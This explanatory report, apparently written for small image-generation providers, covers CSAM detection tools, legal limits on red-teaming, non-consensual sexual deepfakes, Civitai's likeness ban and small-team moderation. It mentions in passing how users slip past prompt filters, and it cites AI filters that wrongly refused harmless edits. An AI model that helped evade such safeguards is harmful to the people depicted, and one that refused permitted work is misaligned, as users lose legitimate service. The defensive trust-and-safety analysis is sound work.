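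A service that reviews only the pictures its classifier flags will not find the ones it missed. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* describes moderators who also check a sample of the content that the filters passed. This is sensible, but a small random sample will rarely find anything. The example service misses one abusive picture every two days, which is about 1 in 20,000 of the pictures that pass. A moderator who checked 100 of those at random each day would need more than six months, on average, to find one. It makes more sense to sample pictures that scored just below the threshold or came from accounts with earlier warnings.

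### Tools a small firm can get

A small provider does not have to build these systems, and several are free. Providers more often struggle to be accepted as users or to find the time to install them.

| Tool | What it detects | Who can use it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer Match (Thorn) | Known images and videos | Paying customers | From $30,720 a year |
| Safer Enterprise (Thorn) | Known and suspected new CSAM; text about exploitation | Customers able to run part of it on their own servers | From $45,384 a year, plus hosting |
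| Hive | The same kinds of material, using Thorn's technology | Hive's customers | No list price |
| PhotoDNA (Microsoft) | Known images; a separate version covers video | Companies that obtain a licence | Free |
| Google's tools | Known videos; images that may be new CSAM | Organisations that Google approves | Free |
| Cloudflare's scanning tool | Known images on pages served through Cloudflare | Cloudflare's customers | Free |
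| PDQ (Meta) | Known images, if the user has a hash list | Anyone | Free |
| Hotline hash lists | Nothing alone; they supply the fingerprints | Companies registered with NCMEC; members of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) | Free from NCMEC; IWF members pay a fee |
| Open classifiers | Nudity or apparent age | Anyone | Free |

The prices for Safer come from Amazon's cloud marketplace and cover up to a million checks a month. Thorn also negotiates individual contracts. Neither Thorn's nor Hive's product pages give a false positive rate, so a buyer cannot do the calculation above before a trial.

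A service that makes 10,000 pictures a day makes about 300,000 a month. Safer Enterprise counts a hash comparison and a classification as separate checks, so running both on every picture takes 600,000 checks, and classifying every prompt raises the total to 900,000. The smallest plan would barely cover this, at about 1.2 cents a picture. Some businesses could afford that, but OpenDream earned only $24,000 to $36,000 a year, by its seller's account.

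Thorn charges only 40 per cent more for ten times as many checks, so the smallest companies pay the most per check.

PhotoDNA is the usual free tool for checking uploads. The Tech Coalition is an industry association of 60 companies that work together against online child abuse. Its *Annual transparency report 2025* shows that, of the 57 members that answered its survey, 37 used PhotoDNA, 21 used Thorn's hashing and 13 used PDQ. The Coalition also runs Pathways, a free programme that advises non-members and helps them get a PhotoDNA licence. Stability AI took part in Pathways before it joined the Coalition.

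Cloudflare's tool is easy to switch on, but it fits a generation service poorly. It checks images as the site delivers them to visitors, so it may catch a known file in a public gallery but does not stop that file from reaching the model. Google's image classifier suits a generation service better because it prioritizes possible new CSAM for human review.

Anyone can download open classifiers for nudity and age, and these may be good enough for a service that bans all sexual content. However, their developers don't normally train them on CSAM, so a provider that wants to detect it has to combine the nudity and age scores itself and accept the errors of both classifiers.

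The advertised size of a hash list is a poor guide to its quality. Thorn advertises more than 172.5 million hashes and Hive more than 57 million, although Hive's matching uses Thorn's database. One figure may be older. A single video can also produce many hashes. Of the hashes Thorn counted in March 2026, 64 million came from videos and 6.3 million from images.

Installation is a further cost, and estimates of it vary widely. Ofcom, the British regulator for online services, put the cost of adding CSAM detection at £16,000 to £319,000, including 2 to 18 months of an engineer's time. The software firm Cyacomb, in an account published by the trade body ScotlandIS, reported that a small platform could install its matching software in less than two weeks for well under £5,000. Cyacomb was promoting its own product, and its figure covers only the technical work. Still, the lower figure is plausible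 for a simple service, because a hash check is a small addition to a site that already processes uploads.

A provider can also rent a model from a company that does some of the checking. Stability AI filters the prompts, uploads and outputs that pass through its paid interface and compares uploads with Thorn's hash list. Businesses can attach an identifier to each of their users, and Stability AI's moderators contact the business if a user misuses the service. The business still has to find and ban that user, and it must accept Stability AI's rules, including the ban on sexual content.

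### Testing without breaking the law

The direct way to test these checks would be to try to make the service produce CSAM, but in the United States this could itself be a crime. Meta told Thorn that federal law forbids creating or attempting to create CSAM, even to test a safety system. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) explains that companies and researchers who do such tests have no federal protection. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own possession law, but the exemption does not bind federal prosecutors.

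Requests for sexual images of fictional children still carry legal risk. *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, an article by the law firm Traverse Legal, notes that section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers obscene images of minors even if no real child exists. Prosecutors have used this section to charge a man accused of making such images with Stable Diffusion.

People who develop or provide a model may face criminal liability, as well as those who use it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) found that this could include independent developers, researchers and company representatives. Liability may depend on the kind of image, the model's intended purpose and the company's moderation policies. In a very small firm, the founder may be both the developer and the company's representative, and may have no legal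 department to consult before testing a model.

Even specialists work under these limits. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when a detection model performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to hold CSAM. The team would do more adversarial testing if the law were clearer.

Pfefferkorn has proposed a narrow federal exemption, limited to a company's employees and contractors to stop offenders from posing as testers. She has met resistance in Congress from people who think an exemption would reward large technology companies. The Justice Department could also promise publicly not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith computer security research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks American states to protect good-faith prevention work, but state protections would not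 solve the federal problem.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence had not come into force in the version of the Act current in August 2026. Exemptions are not automatic, but ministers may permit relevant organisations to possess such tools for purposes such as testing what a model can do, according to the UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

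According to an earlier UK government paper, the defence works through regulations and covers only people whom the Secretary of State has authorised. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the plan was meant for technology firms and child safety charities. A small provider cannot authorise itself as a tester, and UK authorisation would not protect it from US law.

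Without such permission, a provider can test the parts of its system separately:

- **Prompt filter.** Staff can disconnect the image model and run prompts that the service has already refused, mixed with innocent ones that use similar words. No picture can result.
- **Hash matching.** They can add the hash of a harmless picture to a private list, then upload resized and compressed copies to see whether the alarm works.
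- **Age estimation.** They can use ordinary photos of clothed people whose ages they know and who have agreed to this use, or whose parents have.
- **Sexual content.** They can test the model and the output filter with requests for adult nudity, if the law and the model's licence allow it.

Stability AI tests its models with prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as a substitute for testing for CSAM. It tested all its models this way in the year to April 2025 and reported no problems related to CSAM. The reasoning is that a model unable to depict sexual content involving adults is unlikely to depict it involving children. The test is of little use to a service that allows adult content, because its model is meant to generate that content.

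Before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3, a British police unit that investigates online child abuse tried to generate CSAM with it and failed. Few small companies could arrange such a test. It provides better evidence than a test with adult prompts, but it does not cover variants that other people may have trained later.

Testers can use a lawful substitute to check whether a model combines ideas, as Creţu and colleagues did with pictures of children wearing glasses. Results are hard to compare between companies. In *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, Portnoff lists the lack of standard test data and legal uncertainty among the main obstacles to assessing models. Google used more than 19,000 adversarial prompts and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024, while a small provider may have time for a few hundred.

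Any test that produces images could yield something illegal by accident. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) advises companies to decide in advance how they will handle and report such material. The coalition's members have written a CyberTipline template for material produced in testing, which makes clear that there is no ordinary suspect or victim. Before the first test, staff should know whom to call if such an image appears, and they should not save it to show a colleague.

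### What report counts measure

Runway sent 516 reports to the CyberTipline in 2025. It compares everything users upload with lists of known CSAM, scans uploads with a classifier for new CSAM, and uses other classifiers to identify attempts to make it. Stability AI sent 13 reports between April 2024 and April 2025. The roughly 40-fold difference in reports does not measure how safe the two services were or how well they detected abuse.

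The number of reports depends on how many people use a service, how hard the company looks and what it chooses to report. Neither company said how many pictures it had checked when it published its total. They also counted over different periods, and Stability AI sometimes filed several reports about one user.

| Company | Period | Reports | What the count reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 2025 | 516 | CSAM that staff had confirmed |
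| Stability AI | April 2024 to April 2025 | 13 | CSAM detected in users' accounts, sometimes several reports for one user |
| Civitai | Year to April 2025 | 191 | Generated CSAM that staff had confirmed |
| Invoke | Year to April 2025 | 3,302 | Prompts, as Invoke was not scanning uploads or outputs |

The number of reports a service files depends heavily on its reporting rule, as Civitai and Invoke show. Invoke filed the same number of reports as the number of abusive prompts it detected. If Civitai had done the same, it would have filed more than 338,000 reports instead of 191. Under Civitai's rule, Invoke would have filed none, because it could not confirm what its model had produced.

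Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Invoke detected markedly fewer abusive prompts in its latest quarter. Its bans may have been working, but the number would also have fallen if users had found wording that the filter did not recognise.

The Tech Coalition similarly warns that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 test attempts mean something different from 500 in 10 million. A company that wants outsiders to judge its detection should publish how many prompts, uploads and outputs it checked, how many it flagged and how many of those its staff confirmed. It could also publish what it found in samples of unflagged material. Even a small service can keep these counts in its own database without expensive software.

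## Preventing sexual images of real people without consent

Unlike a sexual image of a child, which is abusive regardless of consent, a sexual image of an adult may be lawful or abusive, and the image alone is not enough to tell which. A performer might generate nude pictures of herself to sell to subscribers, and a former boyfriend might generate the same pictures to humiliate her. If the files were identical, no classifier could tell them apart.

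To judge whether a sexual image is consensual, a provider would have to know whether it shows a real person, who that person is and what they agreed to. Consent to a holiday photo does not cover a nude made from it, and even consent to the nude may not cover publishing it. Consent matters even if the image stays private. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised images on X, cites research in which people strongly opposed making such images without consent, as well as sharing them.

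Providers therefore check for things that software can recognise, such as a name in the prompt or a famous face. Most of these checks protect celebrities better than anyone else, although celebrities may no longer be the main targets. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 24,105 faked sexual images and videos on one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. People who were not celebrities appeared in 55.8 per cent of them and were the subject of three quarters of users' requests.

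The first figure is approximate because it comes from a classifier that classified 88 of 100 test pictures correctly. Earlier studies put the share at 4.7 per cent, but that research included MrDeepFakes, a site that accepted only deepfakes of celebrities. Part of the increase therefore comes from studying a different source. The technology has also changed. Copying a particular face used to take about 20 clear photographs, and current tools need only one.

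### Blocking names

In December 2023, Civitai began refusing prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. Reporters from 404 Media tested the filter within days for the article *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The filter blocked requests for two famous singers, but Civitai's generator still made sexual images of other celebrities.

A longer list would have caught more of them, but no list can include every actor and streamer with a following. A prompt can also describe someone without naming them. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) covers 56 attempts to generate an image of the actor Daniel Craig with 14 models, some by name and some by description. The models refused seven times, produced a recognisable likeness 19 times, and failed to produce one the other 30 times. None of the requests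 was sexual, so some of the models' makers may have chosen to allow them.

Name filters do not protect private people, but a text prompt alone can rarely produce their likeness. A model that was not trained on captioned pictures of a woman cannot draw her from her name, so her likeness has to come from an uploaded photo or a LoRA trained on pictures of her.

A service that allows adult content could go further and refuse any sexual prompt that contains a personal name, famous or not. Customers who write about invented characters would have to leave the names out, which seems a minor inconvenience.

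### Refusing sexual results from photos

The rule against generating sexual content from uploaded photos protects private people as well as celebrities. Enforcing it relies on a classifier, which will miss some of that content. The provider also has to decide whether the rule covers underwear, swimwear and suggestive poses.

The service must also mark every picture derived from an uploaded photo, so that the rule still applies if a user turns a photo into an ordinary portrait and later edits the portrait. The rule does not help when the likeness comes from a LoRA, because there is no upload to mark.

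Strict filters also block harmless images. The same week Civitai introduced its name filter, OctoML, the company that ran Civitai's generator, blocked nudity in all the pictures it made for the site. A Civitai employee called OctoML's filter "very conservative" and expected it to block safe images. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a similar mistake by a newer system. In September 2026, a commercial service built on OpenAI's GPT models refused to edit a photo of Taylor Swift, although the edit would have protected her by making her unrecognisable. One refusal doesn't show how often this happens, but providers should expect complaints about wrongful refusals and give users a way to make them.

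Nudify services offer the same kind of editing without the rule. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found 54 of them mentioned in six Reddit communities between June and November 2025. Only one of the 3,683 posts that mentioned such a service also mentioned consent. Two thirds of the posts contained a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits when someone followed it and paid. Other nudify services have reached the public through Apple's and Google's app stores.

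In October 2025 the most mentioned service changed its terms so that it could cancel these credits. Mentions of it fell sharply, though some users moved to other apps. An ordinary art generator that rewards referrals should check where its referral links appear, because its users may be advertising it as a tool for undressing people.

### Matching faces

Face-matching software converts a face into numbers and measures how close they are to the numbers for known people's faces. A service that already refuses to make sexual content from uploaded photos has little need to run face matching on uploads. Matching is more useful on generated pictures, where it can detect a celebrity not named in the prompt.

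As with hash lists, a longer reference list produces more accidental matches. If the software confuses two different people once in a million comparisons, and the service compares each picture with 10,000 public figures, about 1 per cent of pictures of ordinary or invented people will match somebody. At 5,000 such pictures a day, that is 50 false matches. The service would avoid most of these by running the check only on pictures already scored as sexual.

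Deciding who counts as a public figure is also difficult. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a study of 4chan, found that a classifier trained on a fixed set of celebrities was right 68 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 88 per cent when Google's Gemini model judged whether a picture showed a celebrity and a second Gemini agent checked the answer. Without the second step, Gemini too often mistook ordinary people for famous ones.

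These measures don't protect private people, because the service has no reference pictures of them. Someone who has already been targeted could supply a picture and ask the service to refuse requests that use her face, but she would have to trust a tiny company with her biometric data. The service can also compare the faces uploaded to a single account, which requires no reference list. A customer who uploads photos of 30 different women and asks for revealing clothes each time warrants review.

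### Asking for proof of consent

HeyGen, a larger company that makes talking avatars from video, requires the person in the footage to record a statement of consent on camera before it builds a custom avatar. This suits a product where a customer pays every month to use one face in many videos. A customer who wants a single portrait for a few cents is unlikely to record a statement, and a friend in a group photo may not be available to record one.

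Written consent is easier to collect but also easier to fake. The *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy* of 3DExport, a marketplace for 3D models, requires sellers of AI-made likenesses to have written authorisation that covers commercial distribution, and 3DExport can demand to see it. The policy bans sexual deepfakes without exception. A small service could copy both rules. It would then check paperwork only when a question arose, and would never have to rely on it for the most harmful images.

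A user's word is weak evidence that the person depicted has consented. Civitai once let users post paid requests, called bounties, for a model or picture they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) identified four bounties whose posters claimed that the person to be copied was themselves or their spouse. After other users questioned the ethics of one request, its poster said for the first time that the woman in the sample pictures was his wife. Nobody could check this claim, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it.

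Even a recorded statement of consent shows only that a person said certain words, and a controlling partner may have told her to say them. She may also have agreed to one set of pictures and later regret others. The provider therefore has to pair proof of consent with a simple way to withdraw consent, and has to be able to find and delete everything made from that person's likeness.

### Sharing fingerprints of intimate images

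StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults make a hash of an intimate picture on their own phone or computer. The picture stays on the device, and participating companies receive only the hash, which they use to look for matches among the files on their platforms. NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for people who were under 18 when the picture was taken.

Such a list can help a generation service recognise a real intimate picture that someone uploads to alter or animate, and keep known pictures out of a public gallery. It does little against nudification, because the user normally starts with a clothed photo that its subject had no reason to submit to the list, and the resulting picture is new.

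The lists also differ from CSAM lists because no analyst has looked at the pictures. A match shows only that somebody submitted the same image, perhaps by mistake or out of malice. The service can withhold the picture at once, but a person should look at it before the service closes the account.

A provider can also keep a private list of image hashes. When someone reports a fake, staff can add the hashes of the source photo and the pictures made from it, so that the service refuses them next time. The list would not block a different photo of the same person.

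### "Deepfakes on Demand"

LoRAs of real people are a harder problem for the sites that host them, because anyone who downloads the file can use it where no filter applies. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used names, descriptions, tags and download counts to measure how common such models had become. They did not generate any pictures, because that would have meant making deepfakes.

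The study had three parts:

1. **Civitai's celebrity models.** The researchers collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs.
2. **Variants of two popular models.** They examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads, and judged by hand whether each was meant to copy a real person. They counted 2,083 that were, and 96 per cent of these copied women. About nine in ten were on Civitai.
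3. **Rules and ease of use.** They read both sites' terms and looked at what it took to make such a model. Some uploaders had used as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

The well-known 96 per cent figure comes from the second, smaller set. The tags in the first set also skew female, with 6,883 models tagged "female" and 99 tagged "male", although most had neither tag. Not all the targets were stars; one woman whose model was tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

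Another study of Civitai, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), also found large numbers of models of particular people. They made up about 15 per cent of the site's 221,304 add-on files, or roughly 33,000. The study also found that the share of Civitai images rated above "safe for all ages" rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024.

These figures measure how easily people could get the tools, not how many abusive pictures they made, since one download may produce thousands or none. The figures also do not establish what each model was for. Only 77 of the celebrity models were tagged "nude", though 14.5 per cent were tagged "sexy". Uploaders also had good reason to hide a purpose that Civitai's terms forbade.

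Civitai's terms prohibited portraying real people "in any mature or suggestive context", but the site applied this only to what visitors could see there. A model of a real person complied if its sample pictures were innocent, whatever people made with it elsewhere. Users could download it along with a second model trained on a sexual act and combine the two. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes seeing this repeatedly in online groups that made sexual fakes of streamers and little-known Instagram users.

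Only 2,804 people accounted for all the celebrity models. One of them uploaded 975, and almost half uploaded just one. A host with few staff could therefore address a large part of the problem by reviewing the most active uploaders by hand. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning those who break the rules.

### Civitai's route to a ban

Civitai changed its rules on real people in stages.

| Date | Change |
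|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Launches bounties, which users can post for models of real people |
| December 2023 | Blocks prompts that combine certain celebrities' names with sexual terms |
| August 2024 | Forbids bounties for real people |
| Early May 2025 | Stops creators earning money from likenesses and makes these harder to find |
| 22 May 2025 | Bans all likenesses of real people |

Bounties let people pay strangers to reproduce someone's likeness. According to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, at least one early bounty was for a private person with no significant presence online. Michele Alves, an influencer who was the subject of another bounty, said she was "very afraid of what this can become".

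Ghosh and colleagues later collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They identified 323 for real people, of whom 289 were women and 31 were men. Only 24 of the 323 were openly for mature content. That count may understate sexual use, because most bounties on the site asked for a LoRA, and a LoRA made for an innocent purpose can later be used to make sexual images. Mature-content bounties of all kinds paid about $6 on average.

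Civitai did not fully enforce its rules on images of real people. Its notice for requests involving real people limited them to work-safe pictures and told the person concerned how to ask for removal. The notice was missing from 10 of the 24 mature requests, where it mattered most, and from about 14 per cent of the others. Requests for real people continued to appear after Civitai banned them in August 2024. Civitai sells the currency used for such requests and could have held each new one until a moderator approved it, which would have meant reviewing about ten a day.

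404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in May 2025, Civitai first cut off income from likenesses of real people but kept them on the site. Within weeks, it banned them entirely, as a condition of talks with new payment companies. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) also cites new laws, including the US Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

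The ban covers every image of a real person, famous or not, even if the image is innocent. It includes fan art of a film character if the image shows the actor, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. This is much broader than a ban on sexual images, but it closes the gap that Hawkins and colleagues found, because non-sexual sample images are no longer enough to make a model compliant.

A ban on sexual images of real people without their consent is hardest to enforce for private people. Software can look for celebrities' names in titles and tags, but as Maiberg points out, it cannot recognise a model of someone it has never seen. A host could make a few clothed test pictures with each new model and check whether the same face keeps appearing. If it does, the uploader would have to show that the face is invented or that the person agreed. This check would also flag many fictional characters,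 so someone would have to review the results.

### What the ban achieved

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Users put more than 5,000 copies of these models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them, and users needed a separate index to learn what each file was. 404 Media traced the copies using a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic.

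Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. 404 Media found nothing in its rules that explicitly forbade models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues thought that such models probably broke a rule against publishing content without the consent of the people it represents. A host that wants to refuse such models should explicitly prohibit them in its terms.

Other evidence suggests that the ban hindered the people it targeted, at least at first. Maiberg quotes a prolific maker of sexual fakes who complained that the removals had really affected him, and a member of the copying project who said that many thousands of models "cannot be backed up". In July 2025 a 4chan user wrote that people now had to make private replacements and that he could not find the models he wanted of two women.

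Medeiros and colleagues found that discussion of models, guides and file-sharing links rose briefly in July and August 2025 on the 4chan threads they studied, which they read as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, so the rise cannot be compared with discussion before the ban. They also found guides on 4chan with links to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities, shared through a file-sharing network that no single company controls.

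*From Celebrities to Anyone* reports that 63 per cent of the sexual models 4chan users shared through one archive site in early 2026 had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. The sample included only working links, so it excluded models that had vanished for good. The figure is therefore not the share of deleted models that survive, and it is weaker evidence against the ban than it appears.

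Among the images that the same study traced to a model, SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion for which many celebrity LoRAs exist, accounted for 36 per cent of those of celebrities but only 18 per cent of those of other people. A more basic limit of removing celebrity LoRAs is that it will not stop someone from making a nude image of a classmate, since he can do that from a single photo without a LoRA of her.

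None of these sources measures how many abusive images people made before and after the ban, so its overall effect is unknown. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that action by individual platforms is necessary but insufficient, and cite earlier research in which content removed from one platform moved to others. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, put more weight on inconvenience, arguing that making abuse slower and harder reduces it even when determined people can still succeed.

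Kamachee and colleagues mainly compare two image models from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and filtered celebrities' names and sexual content. The filters were imperfect, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used the model on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that anyone who downloaded the model could switch off, and its variants became standard tools for making such images. The two models also differed in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filters. But it fits what happened at Civitai, where the most damaging files were those that users could download.

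This evidence suggests that Civitai's ban was worthwhile but would have helped more two years earlier. By the end of 2024, people had downloaded the celebrity models almost 15 million times, and Civitai could not recall the copies. A new host can refuse likeness models from its first day, so it will have none to migrate.

### Satire, fan art and consenting adults

Broad bans also remove lawful work. Two of the models that users copied to Hugging Face reproduced Vladimir Putin's likeness, and 404 Media notes that people might want these to mock or criticise him. Cartoonists draw politicians without asking permission, and a rule that required consent would let politicians block caricatures of themselves. Historical scenes, fan art and jokes among friends also use real faces, usually without harming anyone.

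A service that only generates pictures can allow political satire, such as a politician in a clown costume, while refusing to make sexual pictures of any real person, including politicians. This would block some sexual satire, but a two-person company is not equipped to judge which nude pictures of a head of government make a political point. Deceptive pictures, such as a faked arrest, would need a separate rule.

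A site that lets users download models can't make the same distinction, because it doesn't see what users make with them. Civitai tried to for years with its rule about mature contexts. The site could instead restrict models of public figures to its own generator, as Civitai does with some models. It would then have to keep a list of the people it considers public figures and defend its choices when someone on the list objects.

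The strongest argument against banning all sexual images of real people is that some adults consent to them. Some performers earn their living from pictures of themselves, and generating a picture may be safer or more private than posing for one. Civitai said it was working with other companies on standards for verifying consent that might one day let it allow likeness models again.

Until such standards exist, a service that wants these customers could limit sexual images to the account holder's own face, checked against an identity document and a live video. That would exclude couples and anyone acting for a performer, but the service would not have to judge claims about people who are not present. It would also be storing identity documents alongside sexual images of the same people, which is dangerous for a small company. Most small providers would do better to refuse sexual images of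 real people altogether.

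## Moderating with a small staff

Filters make most moderation decisions, but people still have to read users' reports, check what the filters flag and correct their mistakes. Civitai is the best-documented example of a small team doing this work. It has published its budget and moderation figures, and it took part in four rounds of Thorn's child safety progress reports for the period to April 2025.

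### Civitai's staff and budget

At the end of 2024 Civitai had 22 staff in five countries. According to its transparency report for that year, about 40 per cent of them, or roughly nine people, handled moderation, community and content creation. Civitai did not say how many of the nine were full-time moderators.

| Civitai in 2024 | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Images and videos generated | 599.6 million | 1.6 million |
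| Images published | 39.9 million | 109,000 |
| Reports received | 586,800 | 1,600 |
| Reports acted on | 338,500 | 925 |
| Images removed | 730,000 | 2,000 |
| Models removed | 4,500 | 12 |
| Accounts banned | 17,500 | 48 |

Not all of these removals concerned abuse. The removed models include duplicate uploads, and the banned accounts include bots. Civitai removed more than two images for every report it acted on, so its software or staff probably found many of them before any user complained, although one report about an account can lead to the removal of many images.

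Civitai spent a combined $379,500 on safety measures, legal fees and public relations. That was about 7 per cent of its costs, or 63 cents for every 1,000 images and videos generated, and less than a third of what it spent on GPUs. The figure excludes salaries. If the nine people earned the company's average, their pay would add about $1 million and bring the total to roughly 27 per cent of costs. That estimate is probably too high, since moderators usually earn less than engineers and some of the nine did other work.

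The company had costs of about $5.2 million and revenue of about $2.1 million. A service funded only by its customers' payments could not have afforded a team of this size.

### How much work the reports make

If each report takes a minute, 1,600 reports a day need about 27 hours of review. Over a seven-day week, that is full-time work for between four and five people. But nobody should look at disturbing pictures for eight hours a day. If moderators review for five hours a day and work 225 days a year, the same reports need almost nine people, the size of Civitai's entire moderation, community and content group.

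The one-minute figure is an assumption, because a moderator can correct a picture's age rating in a few seconds, but a complaint about a model may mean studying its description and dozens of sample pictures. The workload was also rising. Civitai told Portnoff and Simpson that it had received 710,256 user reports in the year to April 2025, or more than 1,900 a day.

Civitai also said that staff review every prompt its filters flag, in addition to user reports. The 338,292 prompts it counted as attempts to sexualise children would add more than 900 items a day, though a moderator can save time by reviewing all of one user's prompts together.

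Civitai made the same claim about finished pictures, which is harder to believe. With 1.6 million generations a day, even a 1 per cent false positive rate would produce 16,000 false alarms a day, which would take about 270 hours to review at a minute each. Either Civitai's software discards or combines most alarms before a person sees them, or staff review only some of them.

The social network Bluesky is much larger, but its moderators have a similar load. Bluesky received 6.48 million reports in 2024, and Engadget's *Bluesky's 2024 moderation report shows how quickly harmful content grew* puts its moderation team at about 100. That is roughly 65,000 reports a year per person, almost the same as at Civitai if all nine people moderated. The work differs, because most of Bluesky's reports concerned things like harassment, spam and misleading content. Still, Civitai's team was not unusually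 small for the number of complaints it received.

A team the size of Civitai's could not look at every image. Spending five seconds on each image published in 2024 would have taken about 27 full-time people, more than its entire staff.

A smaller service has less to review, but its fixed costs stay the same. At Civitai's rates, the example service, which makes 10,000 pictures a day, would receive about ten user reports and about three prompts that sexualise children each day, which one person could review in a quarter of an hour. Reviewing false alarms from its image classifier would take longer. It would receive fewer user reports if its pictures were private by default. But at 63 cents per 1,000 pictures, its annual safety budget would be about $2,300, less than a tenth of the price of Thorn's cheapest plan.

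### From fixed rules to written policies

Civitai changed its filters during 2025 so that the same staff could respond faster. According to its own account, *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the system relied at the start of the year on word patterns covering 18,000 concepts and their variations. OpenAI's moderation service also scanned prompts.

As a third layer, Civitai attached small add-on files, which it calls semi-permeable membranes, to some of the image models it ran. A membrane works like a LoRA in reverse, weakening the model's ability to combine certain things in one picture. This saves review time because the model is less likely to make forbidden pictures. By April 2025 Civitai had applied the current version of the membranes to only one series of models. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the membrane.

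Changing the filter's word patterns took days. When moderators noticed a new way of asking for forbidden material, someone had to file a request, a developer had to write a fix, and a colleague had to check it before it went live. The old filter stayed in place in the meantime.

In March 2025 Civitai began checking generated images with a vision-language model, which can answer written questions about a picture. Staff write a plain-language policy on what the service forbids, and the software applies it to each image. With a tool from the company Moonbounce, they can test new wording on hundreds of stored images, see which decisions change, and then publish it without an engineer.

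In April 2025, payment processors demanded that Civitai ban more categories of content. The bans it announced covered incest and self-harm, among other subjects, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. Civitai says it met the processors' requirements within hours using its new system, and that the old one would have needed weeks of engineering.

Civitai concluded that speed of change "matters more than initial accuracy". That is reasonable for most rules, such as which swimwear pictures belong in a general gallery, because staff can correct an error the next day. It is a poor principle for CSAM, because correcting the filter later does not undo the release of a picture.

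A test on a few hundred images is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a new policy makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen images, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (at that rate, a test of 300 images would show no errors about 5 per cent of the time). On a site that makes 1.6 million pictures a day, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 16,000 wrong decisions daily. A small provider that copies the method should include many difficult cases in its test set, have a second person approve each change and keep the previous version ready to restore.

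Civitai's post is partly an advertisement for its own progress and for Moonbounce. The claim about speed is credible, because editing a paragraph is quicker than rewriting code. But Civitai published no error rates for either system, so it is unknown whether the new filters miss less.

### Ratings by users

In May 2025 Civitai added a game called Knights of New Order, in which users rate how sexual or violent other people's images are. By November users were submitting millions of ratings a month. If each rating takes five seconds, a million ratings take about 1,400 hours, which is roughly what eight full-time employees work in a month.

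Players of the game earn "gold", which they can exchange for currency to spend on the site. In the version described in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), most players earn 100 gold for each correct vote, and 400 gold buys one unit of the site's currency. More experienced and accurate players earn up to 50% more. Beginners earn rewards only for reaching new levels and playing on consecutive days, not for individual votes, which gives people less reason to open new accounts and click at random.

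Combining several votes makes the result more reliable. If each player is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of five will be right 94 per cent of the time. In practice, players share some of their mistakes. Wagner and Cetinic found that most images on one site were not safe for all ages, and people who spend a lot of time on such a site may all be slow to notice that a picture is sexual. Staff should therefore mix in images with known ratings and check how accurately players rate them.

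Volunteers can help rate ordinary pictures, but they must never see suspected CSAM. A provider that showed them such a picture would be distributing it, and volunteers may not have the legal protection that the provider has when it handles material in order to report it. They also have no training, counselling or confidentiality agreement. Some people would volunteer in the hope of seeing abuse, and could photograph the screen.

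The CSAM checks must therefore come before the game. A picture should enter the volunteers' pool only after it has passed the hash check and scored low on both apparent youth and sexual content. The provider can make these thresholds far stricter than the ones it uses for blocking, because leaving a harmless picture out of the pool has no downside.

Some abusive pictures will still reach players. The rating screen needs a button that immediately removes a picture from every player's queue and sends it to a trained employee. Players should earn nothing extra for pressing it, or they will do it for the money. Using it honestly should not lower a player's accuracy score.

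### What Civitai told Thorn

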